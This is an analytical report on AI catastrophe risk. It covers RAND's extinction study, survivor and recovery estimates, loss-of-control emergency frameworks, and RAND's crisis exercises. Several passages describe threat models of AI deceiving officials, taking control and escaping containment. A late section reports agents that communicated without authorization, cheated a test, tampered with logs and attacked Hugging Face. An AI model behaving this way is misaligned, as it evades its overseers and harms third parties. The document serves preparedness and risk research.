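If N people are alive and a disaster kills a fraction f of them, the number of survivors is

S = N(1 − f)

If a disaster kills 99.99 percent of 8 billion people, S is 800,000 survivors. The team compared this with the *minimum viable population*, the smallest group that could eventually repopulate the earth, which Vermeer puts at a few thousand. If the minimum is 4,000, then 800,000 is 200 times that number, and a disaster would have to kill more than 99.99995 percent of people to leave too few.

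Percentages obscure how much these outcomes differ. Raising the death toll from 99 percent of humanity to 99.99 percent cuts the number of survivors from 80 million to 800,000.

For a disease, f depends on the share of people it infects and the share of those it kills. A pathogen that killed everyone it infected but missed one person in 10,000 would also leave 800,000 survivors. For this reason, Vermeer's team focused more on isolation than on lethality. People facing a pandemic that might end the species would inevitably cut themselves off from one another, and the communities that managed to do so would survive however deadly the disease was.

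### What the team found for each route

The study found that nuclear weapons were the least likely route to extinction. Nine countries hold more than 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI system launched them all, Vermeer writes, some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. The warheads could not irradiate all the usable farmland, and Vermeer compares the fires with the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, as the 2024 assessment did. The Sociable quotes the authors as finding "no plausible way" for AI to overcome the constraints.

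The RAND researchers did find ways AI could cause a nuclear war. A government might use AI in its decisions about nuclear weapons, or an AI system might deceive the officials who control the weapons or gain unauthorized control of them. According to the Existential Risk Observatory, the researchers considered deception and unauthorized control serious risks but not existential ones, because a single nuclear winter would probably not cause extinction. Their test therefore excluded a risk that could kill billions of people.

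The finding on pathogens is less definite, and its tone varies between accounts. In the report, the researchers could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out. In Scientific American, Vermeer calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat and thinks near-total lethality is probably achievable. The obstacle is isolated communities, which an AI system would have to take further action against after the pandemic had killed most people.

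Geoengineering came closest to disproving the hypothesis. If AI only accelerated ordinary climate change, people would move, as far as the poles if necessary, and the species would survive. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for centuries. The authors concluded that enough of them could make the whole earth uninhabitable, and called this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". They also found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing such an outcome.

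So the study's firmest finding about damage concerns the route least connected to AI. If the gases would make the earth uninhabitable, they would do so whether a government, a cult or an AI system released them. The finding is about atmospheric chemistry, and it supports restricting the gases at least as well as it supports restricting AI.

According to Vermeer, none of the scenarios could happen by accident, and each would be immensely hard to carry out. But an actor could combine methods, and the authors acknowledge that a disease might then not need to be almost universally lethal. The arithmetic for a single method therefore doesn't show how many people would survive if an actor used several.

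### Four capabilities, and the power supply

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help it while hiding its actions from others, and the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it. Vermeer nevertheless thinks someone could plausibly create a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally, because developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous and have observed that it can scheme.

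The study comes closest to describing the aftermath when it discusses the requirement that AI operate without people. In the pathogen scenario, the people who run power plants and data centers die too. Once enough of them are dead, the infrastructure that AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down", according to a passage quoted in The Sociable. Any survivors in isolated places would then be safe from the AI, but they could still starve.

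Neither Vermeer's article nor the passages that The Sociable quotes indicate how many people would have to die before the power failed, or how long that would take. Researchers could investigate both questions without any theory of superintelligence, because a power station has a known number of staff and a known supply of fuel. The findings would also help planners work out much of how survivors would live, because the power failure that stopped the AI would also stop water pumps and hospital equipment.

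One skeptical argument gives this dependence on infrastructure much more weight. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning of people who differ over AI risk, attributes it to a single speaker. The argument is that current and near-future systems can't sustain or reproduce themselves without human infrastructure, and that superintelligence will probably arrive before that changes. A powerful AI system that brought down civilization would therefore fail too, and some humans would survive. RAND's study doesn't go this far, because it treats the ability to run without people as something an AI system might acquire. RAND's position is stronger, because the skeptical argument depends on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive before AI systems can sustain themselves.

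### Consequence analysis with one threshold

Counting survivors is consequence analysis, and it gives the RAND study a number that distinguishes outcomes, which Harris and colleagues' comparison with weapons of mass destruction lacked. But the study uses that number only to decide whether a scenario is an extinction threat, and it rules out any scenario in which S is above the minimum viable population. A war that killed 7 billion people would therefore be classified the same way as one that killed nobody. Kahn's table was meant to prevent that kind of grouping.

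There is a decent argument for a strict threshold. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people who estimate the probability of "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization. Two people who give the same figure may be worried about different things. RAND used one meaning throughout, so readers know exactly which claim it tested.

The RAND researchers doubt that the threshold marks the boundary of extinction. In another passage that The Sociable quotes, they write that societal collapse and a much smaller population would make people less resilient to later natural catastrophes, so there could be a high risk of extinction "even with a viable surviving human population". If so, to judge the risk of extinction, an analyst would need to know about aftermath and recovery as well as the number of survivors, including how the survivors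 lived, how quickly their numbers grew and how soon the next disaster came.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses a broader framework that considers extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent human disempowerment together. It includes the preservation of "recovery capacity" among the factors that determine severity, so two disasters with the same death toll could differ greatly in severity, depending on what the survivors had left to rebuild with.

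The narrow threshold also matters for Vermeer's policy advice. He opposes shutting down AI development because, he argues, people care a great deal about its benefits and should not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He may be right, but counting who survives an extinction attempt does little to support his position. Weighing the benefits against the harm requires some estimate of harm short of extinction, and the team excluded such harm at the outset.

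His other recommendations are easier to connect to the analysis. He favors fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and more research on AI safety. Pandemic surveillance can limit the damage after an outbreak has begun, so it belongs in an entry the 2024 assessment had left blank, on reducing the severity of an AI catastrophe. Such a measure was not hard to identify once Vermeer's team had specified a pathogen scenario.

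### Rodriguez on whether survivors would last

Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher funded by the Forethought Foundation, had earlier considered what would happen to this many survivors. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, she assumed that a catastrophe had caused civilization to collapse and asked how likely the collapse was to lead to extinction within about a generation. Like Vermeer's team, she left aside the chance that the catastrophe would happen, and she did not specify AI as the cause. Her scenarios differ in the number of deaths, the damage to infrastructure and the change in climate.

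| Killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within about a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 4 billion | None of importance | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90 percent | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe climate change | "Very unlikely" |
| 99.99 percent | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary climate change | "Fairly unlikely" |

Rodriguez defines collapse as practically all the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, water, power, transport and effective government, producing little or nothing for more than six months. She works through the case of losing half the population, though she doubts it would cause collapse, since the remaining 4 billion people could probably keep the systems running somewhere.

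Survivors would first live on what was left in shops, warehouses and freshwater sources. After a period of hoarding and violence, these supplies would keep a smaller number of people alive for one to ten years. Rodriguez calls this the *grace period*, a term she takes from the science writer Lewis Dartnell, because people could use the time to learn to feed themselves. She expects that several tens of millions would survive indefinitely after the supplies ran out, by hunting, gathering and subsistence farming.

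Taken at face value, a fall from 4 billion people to tens of millions means the collapse would kill almost everyone who had survived the catastrophe, and nearly as many people as the catastrophe itself. Rodriguez may have set the number low, because she was looking for one large enough to rule out extinction. Even so, the example shows how many deaths an estimate can miss if it counts only those on the first day.

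Her evidence on whether people could learn in time is mixed. More than 100 men of the Franklin Expedition, stranded in the Arctic, slowly died in a region where the Inuit had hunted successfully for millennia. Their training, fitness and extensive supplies did not make up for their lack of local knowledge. But she also estimates that the world has between 1 and 2 billion subsistence farmers, and thinks at least a tenth of them would still have the land and materials to carry on.

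If 90 percent of people died and there was a nuclear winter, Rodriguez expects that between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions would survive it on stored food, fishing and modified farming. The cold would last a decade at most, after which ordinary farming could resume. If 99.99 percent died, she expects that later shocks would reduce the 800,000 survivors to tens of thousands. Her main worries are that she has underestimated these shocks, and that groups afraid of infection might avoid one another and become too small to sustain themselves.

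Much of her optimism comes from the number of separate groups. If there are n groups and each has an independent chance q of dying out, the chance that all of them do is

P = qⁿ

Rodriguez starts with 8 million survivors and gives every group a 99 percent chance of dying out, which is extremely pessimistic. If the survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, the chance of extinction is about 1 in 3,000. It rises to 45 percent with 80 groups of 100,000, and to 92 percent with eight groups of a million. The same formula would give RAND's 800,000 survivors a 45 percent chance of extinction if they lived in 80 groups of 10,000 and groups of that size really were so fragile. Rodriguez does not think the larger groups would be that fragile.

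Rodriguez's conclusion about 800,000 survivors is close to RAND's, but the two differ on smaller populations. She puts the minimum viable population at 100 to 1,000, lower than Vermeer's few thousand. In her view, falling below it makes harmful inherited conditions more common but doesn't guarantee extinction, and she notes that 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people. She thinks larger populations are also at risk, with extinction becoming more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, because small groups struggle to grow food and a run of bad luck can wipe them out. She would therefore expect a population of 5,000 to die out, while Vermeer would count it as enough to revive the species.

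Her estimates are judgments, and she presents them as a first step. She reports that she worked 5 to 10 hours on the section about whether a 50 percent loss would cause collapse, using popular books, newspaper opinion pieces and expert interviews. The Cold War recovery studies used far more data, but they covered smaller losses and usually a single country.

Rodriguez also doesn't cover recovery. She left for later essays whether survivors might never regain modern technology or might end up in a permanent dystopia. A world of 50,000 farmers and fishers with no electricity counts as survival in her analysis and in RAND's. A government couldn't use either one to estimate how long it would take to get a hospital working again.

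### If the AI is still there

Rodriguez assumes that no second catastrophe follows the collapse, and her formula treats the groups' fates as independent. A drought in one valley, for example, does not affect a fishing village on another continent. An AI system that was still operating and still trying to kill people would violate both assumptions, because whatever allowed it to destroy one group might work against the rest. Rodriguez warns that the more closely the groups' fates are linked, the more her calculation understates the chance of extinction.

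The Existential Risk Observatory's criticism centers on this possibility. It argues that conquerors seldom kill everyone in a territory, because they need only destroy enough of the population's ability to resist. It gives the example of the Netherlands, a country of 9 million that surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI system might need even less force if it could manipulate people's beliefs or pay them to work for it. The Observatory argues that once the AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any timespan. A reply in the comments adds that the AI would have no need to hurry, since it would have billions of years.

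If this is right, surviving the first attack would not be enough to make RAND's 800,000 survivors safe. The objection also weakens the requirement that an AI system be able to run without people. A system in control of a living population could have people maintain its power stations while it built machines to replace those workers, so it would need to run without people only at the end.

The reader who asked for another tool answered that the argument "moves the goalpost", because RAND had deliberately limited its study to techniques that might kill everyone, and losing control of an AI system does not make nuclear weapons any more capable of that. The Observatory replied that control does make killing everyone easier, since a ruler can turn one part of a population against another, and past genocides required little technology.

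The reply is a fair defense of the study's scope. Vermeer's team asked whether certain means were enough to kill everyone, and their answer for nuclear weapons holds no matter who controls them. The Observatory concedes that its own scenario is speculative and that calculation could do little to prove or disprove it. The Observatory also doesn't explain how an AI system would take control of the world, or why it would want to kill a population that had already submitted.

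Rotterdam is also a weaker precedent than the ratio of deaths to inhabitants suggests. German troops had already invaded the Netherlands, so the bombing was not the only cause of the surrender. The occupation also ended after five years, which shows that control can be lost. But Allied armies from outside the country ended it, and there would be no outside force to do the same if an AI system controlled the whole world.

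But the objection succeeds against the broader conclusion that AI would find it very hard to kill everyone. RAND's researchers did consider an AI system that kept acting, since they thought it would need to pursue isolated communities, but they mainly treated this as the last stage of an attack, when the power was failing. The Observatory describes an AI system that takes over while the power is on and most people are alive. Calculations about survivors don't apply to that case until the killing starts, and by then the number of survivors would depend on what the AI system chose to do.

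The Observatory's example does imply a death toll for the takeover itself, since applying the Rotterdam ratio to 8 billion people gives about 1 million deaths. That figure is not a usable estimate, but it is well below the 10 million deaths that some researchers require for a global catastrophe, even though the outcome could still be existential. A planner would therefore need to know whether the AI system was still in control before interpreting any death toll. If the system had stopped when the power failed, the survivors would have Rodriguez's grace period to learn to farm. If it had not stopped, the radios and vehicles that she expects to help scattered groups find one another might also help the system find them.

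## Emergency planning for loss of control of an AI system (2025 to 2026)

The Existential Risk Observatory's objection to RAND's extinction study depends on whether an AI system would still be in control after it had attacked. Emergency planners have begun to consider how governments and companies could stop such a system. An early paper, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), examined how well the U.S. federal government could detect and prepare for urgent threats from AI, including loss of control. Gruetzemacher (2026) writes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that the most relevant work is newer. It begins to develop the contingency plans that Harris and colleagues had left to the government.

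### Detection, escalation and containment

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a 61-page RAND report, defines loss of control as situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The definition is fairly broad, since oversight can fail while someone can still switch the system off.

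They divide the response into three stages and find gaps in each. *Detection* means noticing that a system is escaping oversight. Researchers don't agree on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs would be best. Detection relies on tests before a model's release and monitoring by its developer, with few independent checks. A model may behave differently in a test than in use, and nobody may be monitoring the copies that people download and modify.

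*Escalation* means getting the warning to people who can act on it. AI companies' safety frameworks handle this differently, and there is no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. *Containment* means stopping the system from doing more harm. Firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough, and containment may fail if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

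Somani and colleagues recommend a shared definition, better tests, protection for whistleblowers, fast and flexible containment measures, and regular exercises for developers. RAND has also run exercises for senior European officials, which Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. Somani and colleagues' last group of recommendations, "containment and mitigation", covers research on containment, evidence that systems are safe, and security for model weights. In disaster planning, mitigation usually means making a disaster less harmful, for instance by strengthening buildings. Nothing in this group of recommendations would keep a hospital running, although Somani and colleagues give disruption of essential services as a reason for the study.

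The standard cycle for managing computer incidents, from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology, consists of preparation, detection and analysis, containment, eradication, recovery, and a review of what happened. RAND's summary of its findings and recommendations has no recovery stage. Gruetzemacher thinks work on loss of control generally fits a cycle that ends in recovery, but he describes RAND's framework as emphasizing organizational readiness and coordination. Even the standard cycle would address only part of the problem, because its recovery stage mainly involves getting computer systems working again. A country whose ports and hospitals had stopped would also need to recover in the sense Cold War analysts meant.

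### The missing threshold

The lack of a threshold is not unique to AI. *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents* (Hodgson, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022) found that in its early stages a serious cyberattack can be hard to distinguish from an everyday one.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out warning levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, troubling behavior appears in isolated cases among systems in use, or several research findings point to the same problem. At Level 3, the behavior forms a pattern across different uses. Level 4 adds measurable harm and evidence that a system is strategically concealing what it does. At Level 5, corrective measures no longer work and there is "harm at scale". The order is sensible, since a warning system should go off before people get hurt. But an official deciding whether to disconnect a country's networks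 would need to know how much harm to expect, and "harm at scale" doesn't specify an amount.

Another approach sets the threshold by the harm caused. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), which discusses China's preparations, defines an AI catastrophe as an event that causes deaths, injuries or property losses on the scale of a major natural disaster or worse. An event that killed dozens of people could qualify. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

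### Apollo's three degrees

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and similar behavior, has proposed a more detailed scale. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic impact. They then distinguished three degrees:

| Degree | Harm | Can people stop it? | Boundary |
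|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience | Yes, fairly easily | Losses below about $1.4 billion |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Yes, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost | Losses above that, short of an existential catastrophe |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal, such as human extinction | No | Existential catastrophe |

Stix and colleagues don't regard deviations as true loss of control. One of their examples of a deviation is a coding system that wiped a database after someone had told it not to change anything. They derived the $1.4 billion boundary by adjusting a figure from a 2011 U.S. government risk assessment for inflation. That assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion.

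In principle, the degrees reflect two properties. *Severity* is how many people an event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to prevent the AI system from doing more harm and to interrupt the harmful process it has started. Repairing the damage is not part of persistence. In a footnote, Stix and colleagues compare interrupting the process to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, "but not standing the fallen ones back up". A war that ended within an hour could therefore score low on persistence even if the countries involved took fifty years to rebuild.

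In practice, they use estimated economic loss to represent both properties, and convert it to a score:

score = 100 × log₁₀(loss in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A loss of $1.4 billion scores 62, and each tenfold increase adds about 7 points. Each scenario gets the same score for severity and persistence, so all twelve lie on a diagonal line and the second axis adds no information. Stix and colleagues justify using one score for both with evidence that longer blackouts, heat waves and recessions cost more. But the method cannot distinguish a brief, devastating event from a minor one that nobody can stop, and they leave such cases to future research.

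The definitions of the three degrees cover both harm and whether people can stop it, but the scores measure only economic harm. Recovery matters only at the top of the scale, where strict loss of control means that society could never recover. Bounded events have no measure of recovery time, although their losses range from $1.4 billion to nearly 400,000 times as much. The Teton flood killed eleven people, and most of the towns had rebuilt within a year, yet an AI system that caused a similar flood might cross the lower boundary.

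### Damage estimates in dollars

The loss estimates are nevertheless consequence analysis, which makes the playbook a partial exception among the AI studies. Some examples are:

| Scenario | Basis of the estimate | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system hacks into financial systems and steals money | The scenario's own "billions of dollars" | $3 billion |
| AI security software locks administrators out, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl | Hurricanes Sandy and Maria, scaled up to the whole United States | $13.3 trillion |
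| An AI system helps terrorists release biological weapons | COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion |
| People shut down a "production web" that has escaped their control | The first three years of the Great Depression | $16.7 trillion |
| Human extinction | The world's total wealth, averaged with an estimate based on a price per life | $543.5 trillion |

Basing an estimate on a past disaster is practical, but it leaves out much of what happened to people. Stix and colleagues chose Hurricane Maria because it closed ports, severely disrupted health care and left Puerto Rico without electricity for months. An account of the aftermath would start with these conditions, but they used only the cost of the damage, which equaled 87 percent of the island's annual output. Applying that percentage to annual US output gives $25.4 trillion, the top of their range. The production-web scenario includes "decades of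 economic dislocation" and possibly famine. Their estimate for it covers a 15 percent fall in world output, which they acknowledge is extremely conservative, and includes no deaths from hunger.

Another scenario is three months of blackouts in the United States and the European Union, with 5 to 15 percent of electricity demand unmet. Its estimated cost is the missing electricity multiplied by $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour, a value for outages of 8 to 16 hours. That value is reasonable if the blackouts rotate and each district loses power for part of a day. If the same places stayed dark for weeks, backup generators would run out of fuel and the cost per hour would probably rise.

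The extinction estimate shows the limits of measuring severity in dollars. One of its two methods values a human life at $50,000. At that value, an event that killed 20,000 people and had no other costs would total $1 billion and be classified only as a deviation. Stix and colleagues don't apply this value to smaller events, and they suggest that later researchers could measure severity by health or well-being.

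Most of the playbook's practical advice concerns prevention. They recommend limiting where organizations use AI systems, what tools the systems can reach and what they have permission to do. But they expect economic pressure to erode these limits, until "every deployment is a roll of the dice". If each of n deployments had an independent chance p of ending in loss of control, the chance of at least one would be

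P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each deployment independently had a one in 1,000 chance of leading to loss of control, a thousand deployments would give a 63 percent chance of at least one such event. Stix and colleagues don't estimate the chance per deployment, and better safety measures could keep lowering it, so the argument doesn't show that loss of control is likely by any particular date. Still, anyone who accepts the argument has a strong reason to plan for the aftermath. In its summary of the playbook, Apollo Research says only that after a loss of control, attention "shifts to response and recovery (where possible)".

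### A framework with a recovery stage

Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University, gives recovery its own section. Society would have to recover from the damage done by the AI system and by the measures used to stop it, which could be equally destructive. In the worst incidents he considers, governments might have to shut down power and production. He expects this to affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. Even a few days without digital infrastructure could cause severe supply chain shocks.

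Gruetzemacher suggests that governments should use such drastic measures only when the damage from the incident is about as large as the damage the measures would do. This could supply the threshold that RAND found missing, but officials would need estimates of both kinds of damage, and he provides neither. The rule also has to count the damage still to come, because a government that waited until an AI system had done as much harm as a national blackout would act too late.

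His framework addresses a problem that Cold War analysts avoided by assuming that the war ended with the attack. A contained AI system might leave dormant copies of itself, and reconnecting the networks could let it start again. Responders therefore have to remove it before they lift the restrictions. If the system did damage A, and the shutdown costs c per day for t days, the total is

D = A + ct

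The daily harm would probably grow as stocks of food and fuel ran down, so a slow search for hidden copies could do more harm than the original incident. Gruetzemacher thinks recovery could begin once the system was contained, but would be harder while any of it remained. Governments could also leave some networks disconnected indefinitely or replace the equipment, though he doubts they would do so unless the damage had been close to existential.

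Preparing for the aftermath also makes containment more credible, because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know that people can live through it. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends making supplies of food, medicine and power more resilient. RAND similarly suggested in 1958 that civil defense would give the government more freedom of action. But a shutdown that seems survivable might also be easier to order on a false alarm. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) makes a broader case for resilience, arguing that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent part of life.

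Gruetzemacher would judge a recovery not only by how quickly it restored infrastructure but also by whether it avoided concentrating power or closing off future choices. His priorities for restoration include government, digital infrastructure, financial institutions and supply chains, but he does not estimate deaths or recovery time. He acknowledges that the recovery section needs more work. He also notes that the public cannot tell whether the Department of Homeland Security's plans would cope with a nationwide loss of critical infrastructure, which the annex required by the 2022 Act is supposed to cover.

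### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments communicated without authorization. The agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

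The attack supports much of RAND's diagnosis. OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), so both detection and escalation failed. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* dates the behavior to more than two months before the breach. OpenAI (2026) maintains in its technical report that safeguards in its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, the company already had safeguards that could detect the problem but wasn't using them where the agents were running.

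The Institute for Security and Technology's scale is harder to apply. Its middle levels refer to systems in ordinary use, and this was an internal test. But the agents tried to tamper with logs and did real harm, which is closer to the signs of Level 4.

OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a 91-page independent analysis the same day. Its stated aim is to understand the agents' behavior. The analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers events from 26 June to 13 July, although Fortune reports that OpenAI had asked for an analysis only of 7 to 13 July. Neither period includes any repairs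 that Hugging Face made after 13 July.

About seven pages of OpenAI's report set out a plan of action. The headings cover network security, monitoring of the models' reasoning, alignment and the company's incident response process, but not compensation or the restoration of other companies' systems. But OpenAI said in a July update that it had brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to help check what the agents had done to Hugging Face and the "impact to other third parties".

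In Hugging Face's own published account, the employee quoted by Fortune (2026) also emphasized the agent's behavior. His main lesson was that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had acted somewhat cautiously. METR's proposals for future investigations have a similar focus. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions about which models took part, how they reasoned, whether they deceived people and what in their training was responsible. This emphasis is understandable, because it is much stranger for agents to organize an attack on their own than for a company to have to repair its computers.

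But placing the attack on Apollo's scale requires a figure for the losses. Unless they exceeded $1.4 billion, the attack was a deviation, the mildest of the three degrees. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. The attack can be both a deviation and a major warning shot, because the losses from one attack do not show what the same behavior would do in a system that controlled a power grid. Stix and colleagues had allowed for this when they wrote that some deviations might be "canaries in the coal mine".

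## Scenarios played and written: RAND's exercises and AI 2027

A year before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, RAND began asking officials what they would do if such agents got into the power and water supply, which the Hugging Face attack did not affect. RAND's exercises and the written scenario *AI 2027* both tell a story in stages, which can continue after the catastrophe begins. Their writers decide whether the story ends on the first day or years later, when the survivors are growing their own food.

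### Two turns in two hours

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND's "Day After" exercises, in which 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players need no preparation, and each represents a department's interests without having to imitate its head.

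In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information about an unfolding crisis. The players ask questions, discuss the courses of action their staffs have supposedly prepared, and recommend one to the president. The second turn jumps forward to when the crisis has worsened or taken an unexpected direction. The players advise the president again and then review their earlier advice. In some runs, they also work backward from the crisis to ask what could have prevented it or softened its effects. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that otherwise resembles the present.

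The organizers write both turns in advance, so even excellent advice in the first turn can't prevent the events of the second. The exercise can therefore show what officials would want to do, but not whether their actions would save anyone.

Smith and colleagues expect U.S. policy on artificial general intelligence (AGI) to develop through crises, and doubt that the government will deal with AGI mainly through policies it adopts beforehand. This makes it useful to find out early what officials would lack. Notetakers record the questions central to the discussion, the capabilities players wished they had, and the "playbooks", or ready-made plans, that should have been written.

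Girven, who works on RAND's project, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. Shamir and colleagues worked with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, to run exercises in the same format in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials at a time playing Cabinet members.

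Despite the name, the exercises are not always set the day after a disaster. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025), the first report in the series, covers a scenario called Two Moonshots. In Girven's summary, China announces a $200 billion project to build AGI within twelve months, and an American company claims to have built it already and asks Washington for immediate support. The scenario involves a crisis but no disaster. RAND wants each scenario to be both an acute crisis and a signpost toward a future transformed by AI, and neither requires any deaths.

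### The nuclear "Day After" exercises

Both the name and the format come from RAND's earlier work on nuclear weapons. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, and Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) confirm in *Strategic Information Warfare* that RAND first used the method to study nuclear proliferation and related subjects.

Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, describe the original exercises, which RAND ran for the U.S. Air Force after the Soviet Union collapsed. More than 200 people from government, Congress, the armed services, research organizations and the press took part. The four scenarios dealt with a breakdown of central control over the Soviet arsenal, a nuclear-armed opponent in the Middle East, a nuclear attack on South Korea and a nuclear conflict in South Asia. The AI exercises simplify the original format:

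| | Nuclear exercises | AGI exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Teams of 6 to 12 advising the president | 10 to 16 people advising the president |
| First step | "The Day Of": a critical change in the nuclear situation | The crisis begins |
| Second step | "The Day After": someone has used nuclear weapons | The crisis worsens or changes direction |
| Third step | "The Day Before": months or years earlier, when policy could still prevent the crisis or reduce its effects | A similar look backward, in some runs only |
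| Result | A decision memo to the president after each step | Notes on issues, capabilities and playbooks |

Millot and colleagues considered a two-sided game, with one group playing the United States and another playing a new nuclear power. They rejected it because each game might unfold differently, making the results hard to compare, and because running it would distract the researchers from watching the players. The same reasoning would justify the fixed second turn in the AI exercises.

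This ancestry does not connect the AI exercises to the Cold War casualty studies. The nuclear players debated whether the United States should intervene in a distant nuclear war, whether conventional weapons could replace nuclear ones, and how to stop more countries from acquiring the bomb. The main conclusions concern those choices and their implications for the Air Force, not how to feed the people of a bombed city. But by 1993 anyone who needed to know what a nuclear weapon would do to a city could look it up in studies such as *The Effects of Nuclear War*, while the organizers of an AI exercise have no equivalent.

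RAND had also used the method to study cyberattacks in 1995. Between January and June, officials and industry representatives played six versions of a crisis involving Iran, the United States and its allies, in which attacks on information systems could reach the American homeland. Molander and colleagues report that the players broadly agreed that shutting down an infrastructure would not be an effective defense, and some doubted that it would be possible during a crisis. The players were more interested in a "minimum essential information infrastructure", the smallest combination of systems, procedures, laws and tax incentives that would keep the country functioning through a sophisticated attack, but they did not settle how to build one.

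### Twenty-six deaths in Los Angeles

RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a massive cyberattack on American vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems for water and power. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. There are reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible.

The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have established that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and they are undermining economies, armed forces and society. They have no known motive and do not communicate with the players.

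Smith and colleagues give no death toll for the second turn, although the agents have by then spent another week inside systems that people depend on for drinking water. A player deciding whether to order a shutdown would presumably want to know whether 26 people were dead or 26,000. Play ends after the players give their second round of advice, about a week after the first deaths in the story. At that point many households would still have food, and some hospitals would still have fuel for their generators.

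RAND ran the scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Current or former U.S. government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four sessions, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. In every session, the players' first concern was who had launched the attack. They would treat an attack by China as an act of war and perhaps prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. That response would be hard to combine with seeking China's help to lock down networks, which they would need if a rogue AI system was responsible.

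The players also identified some "no-regret" measures that would make sense regardless of who was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure, isolating suspect data centers and preparing to disable dangerous robots. These would limit further damage. The examples don't include emergency water supplies, which would also make sense whatever the cause.

### What the players asked for

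Players in all four sessions wanted to shut down the systems most at risk, but doubted that the government knew how. A shutdown would require a list of those systems, cooperation from the companies that build and operate them, and perhaps physical switches, since software controls might already be compromised. Some of the equipment comes from abroad, so foreign companies would have to cooperate too. Players in 1995 had similar doubts about feasibility but were less attracted to shutdowns.

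The players also wanted to analyze AI models quickly, trace an attack to its source and deter other countries from taking advantage of the crisis. Their ideas for counterattacking the rogue agents ranged from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. A pulse strong enough to stop the agents might also disable the hospitals and water pumps they were trying to protect.

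Some of their requests concern the aftermath more directly. In every session, players thought the agents might have compromised critical infrastructure so badly that operators could not easily recover it. They wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care. These would have to be very different, since a bank can keep a clean copy of its records and software, but a city whose food distribution has failed needs food and a way to deliver it. Smith and colleagues do not specify how many people the backups should serve or for how long, and the scenario gives the players no figures for estimating this.

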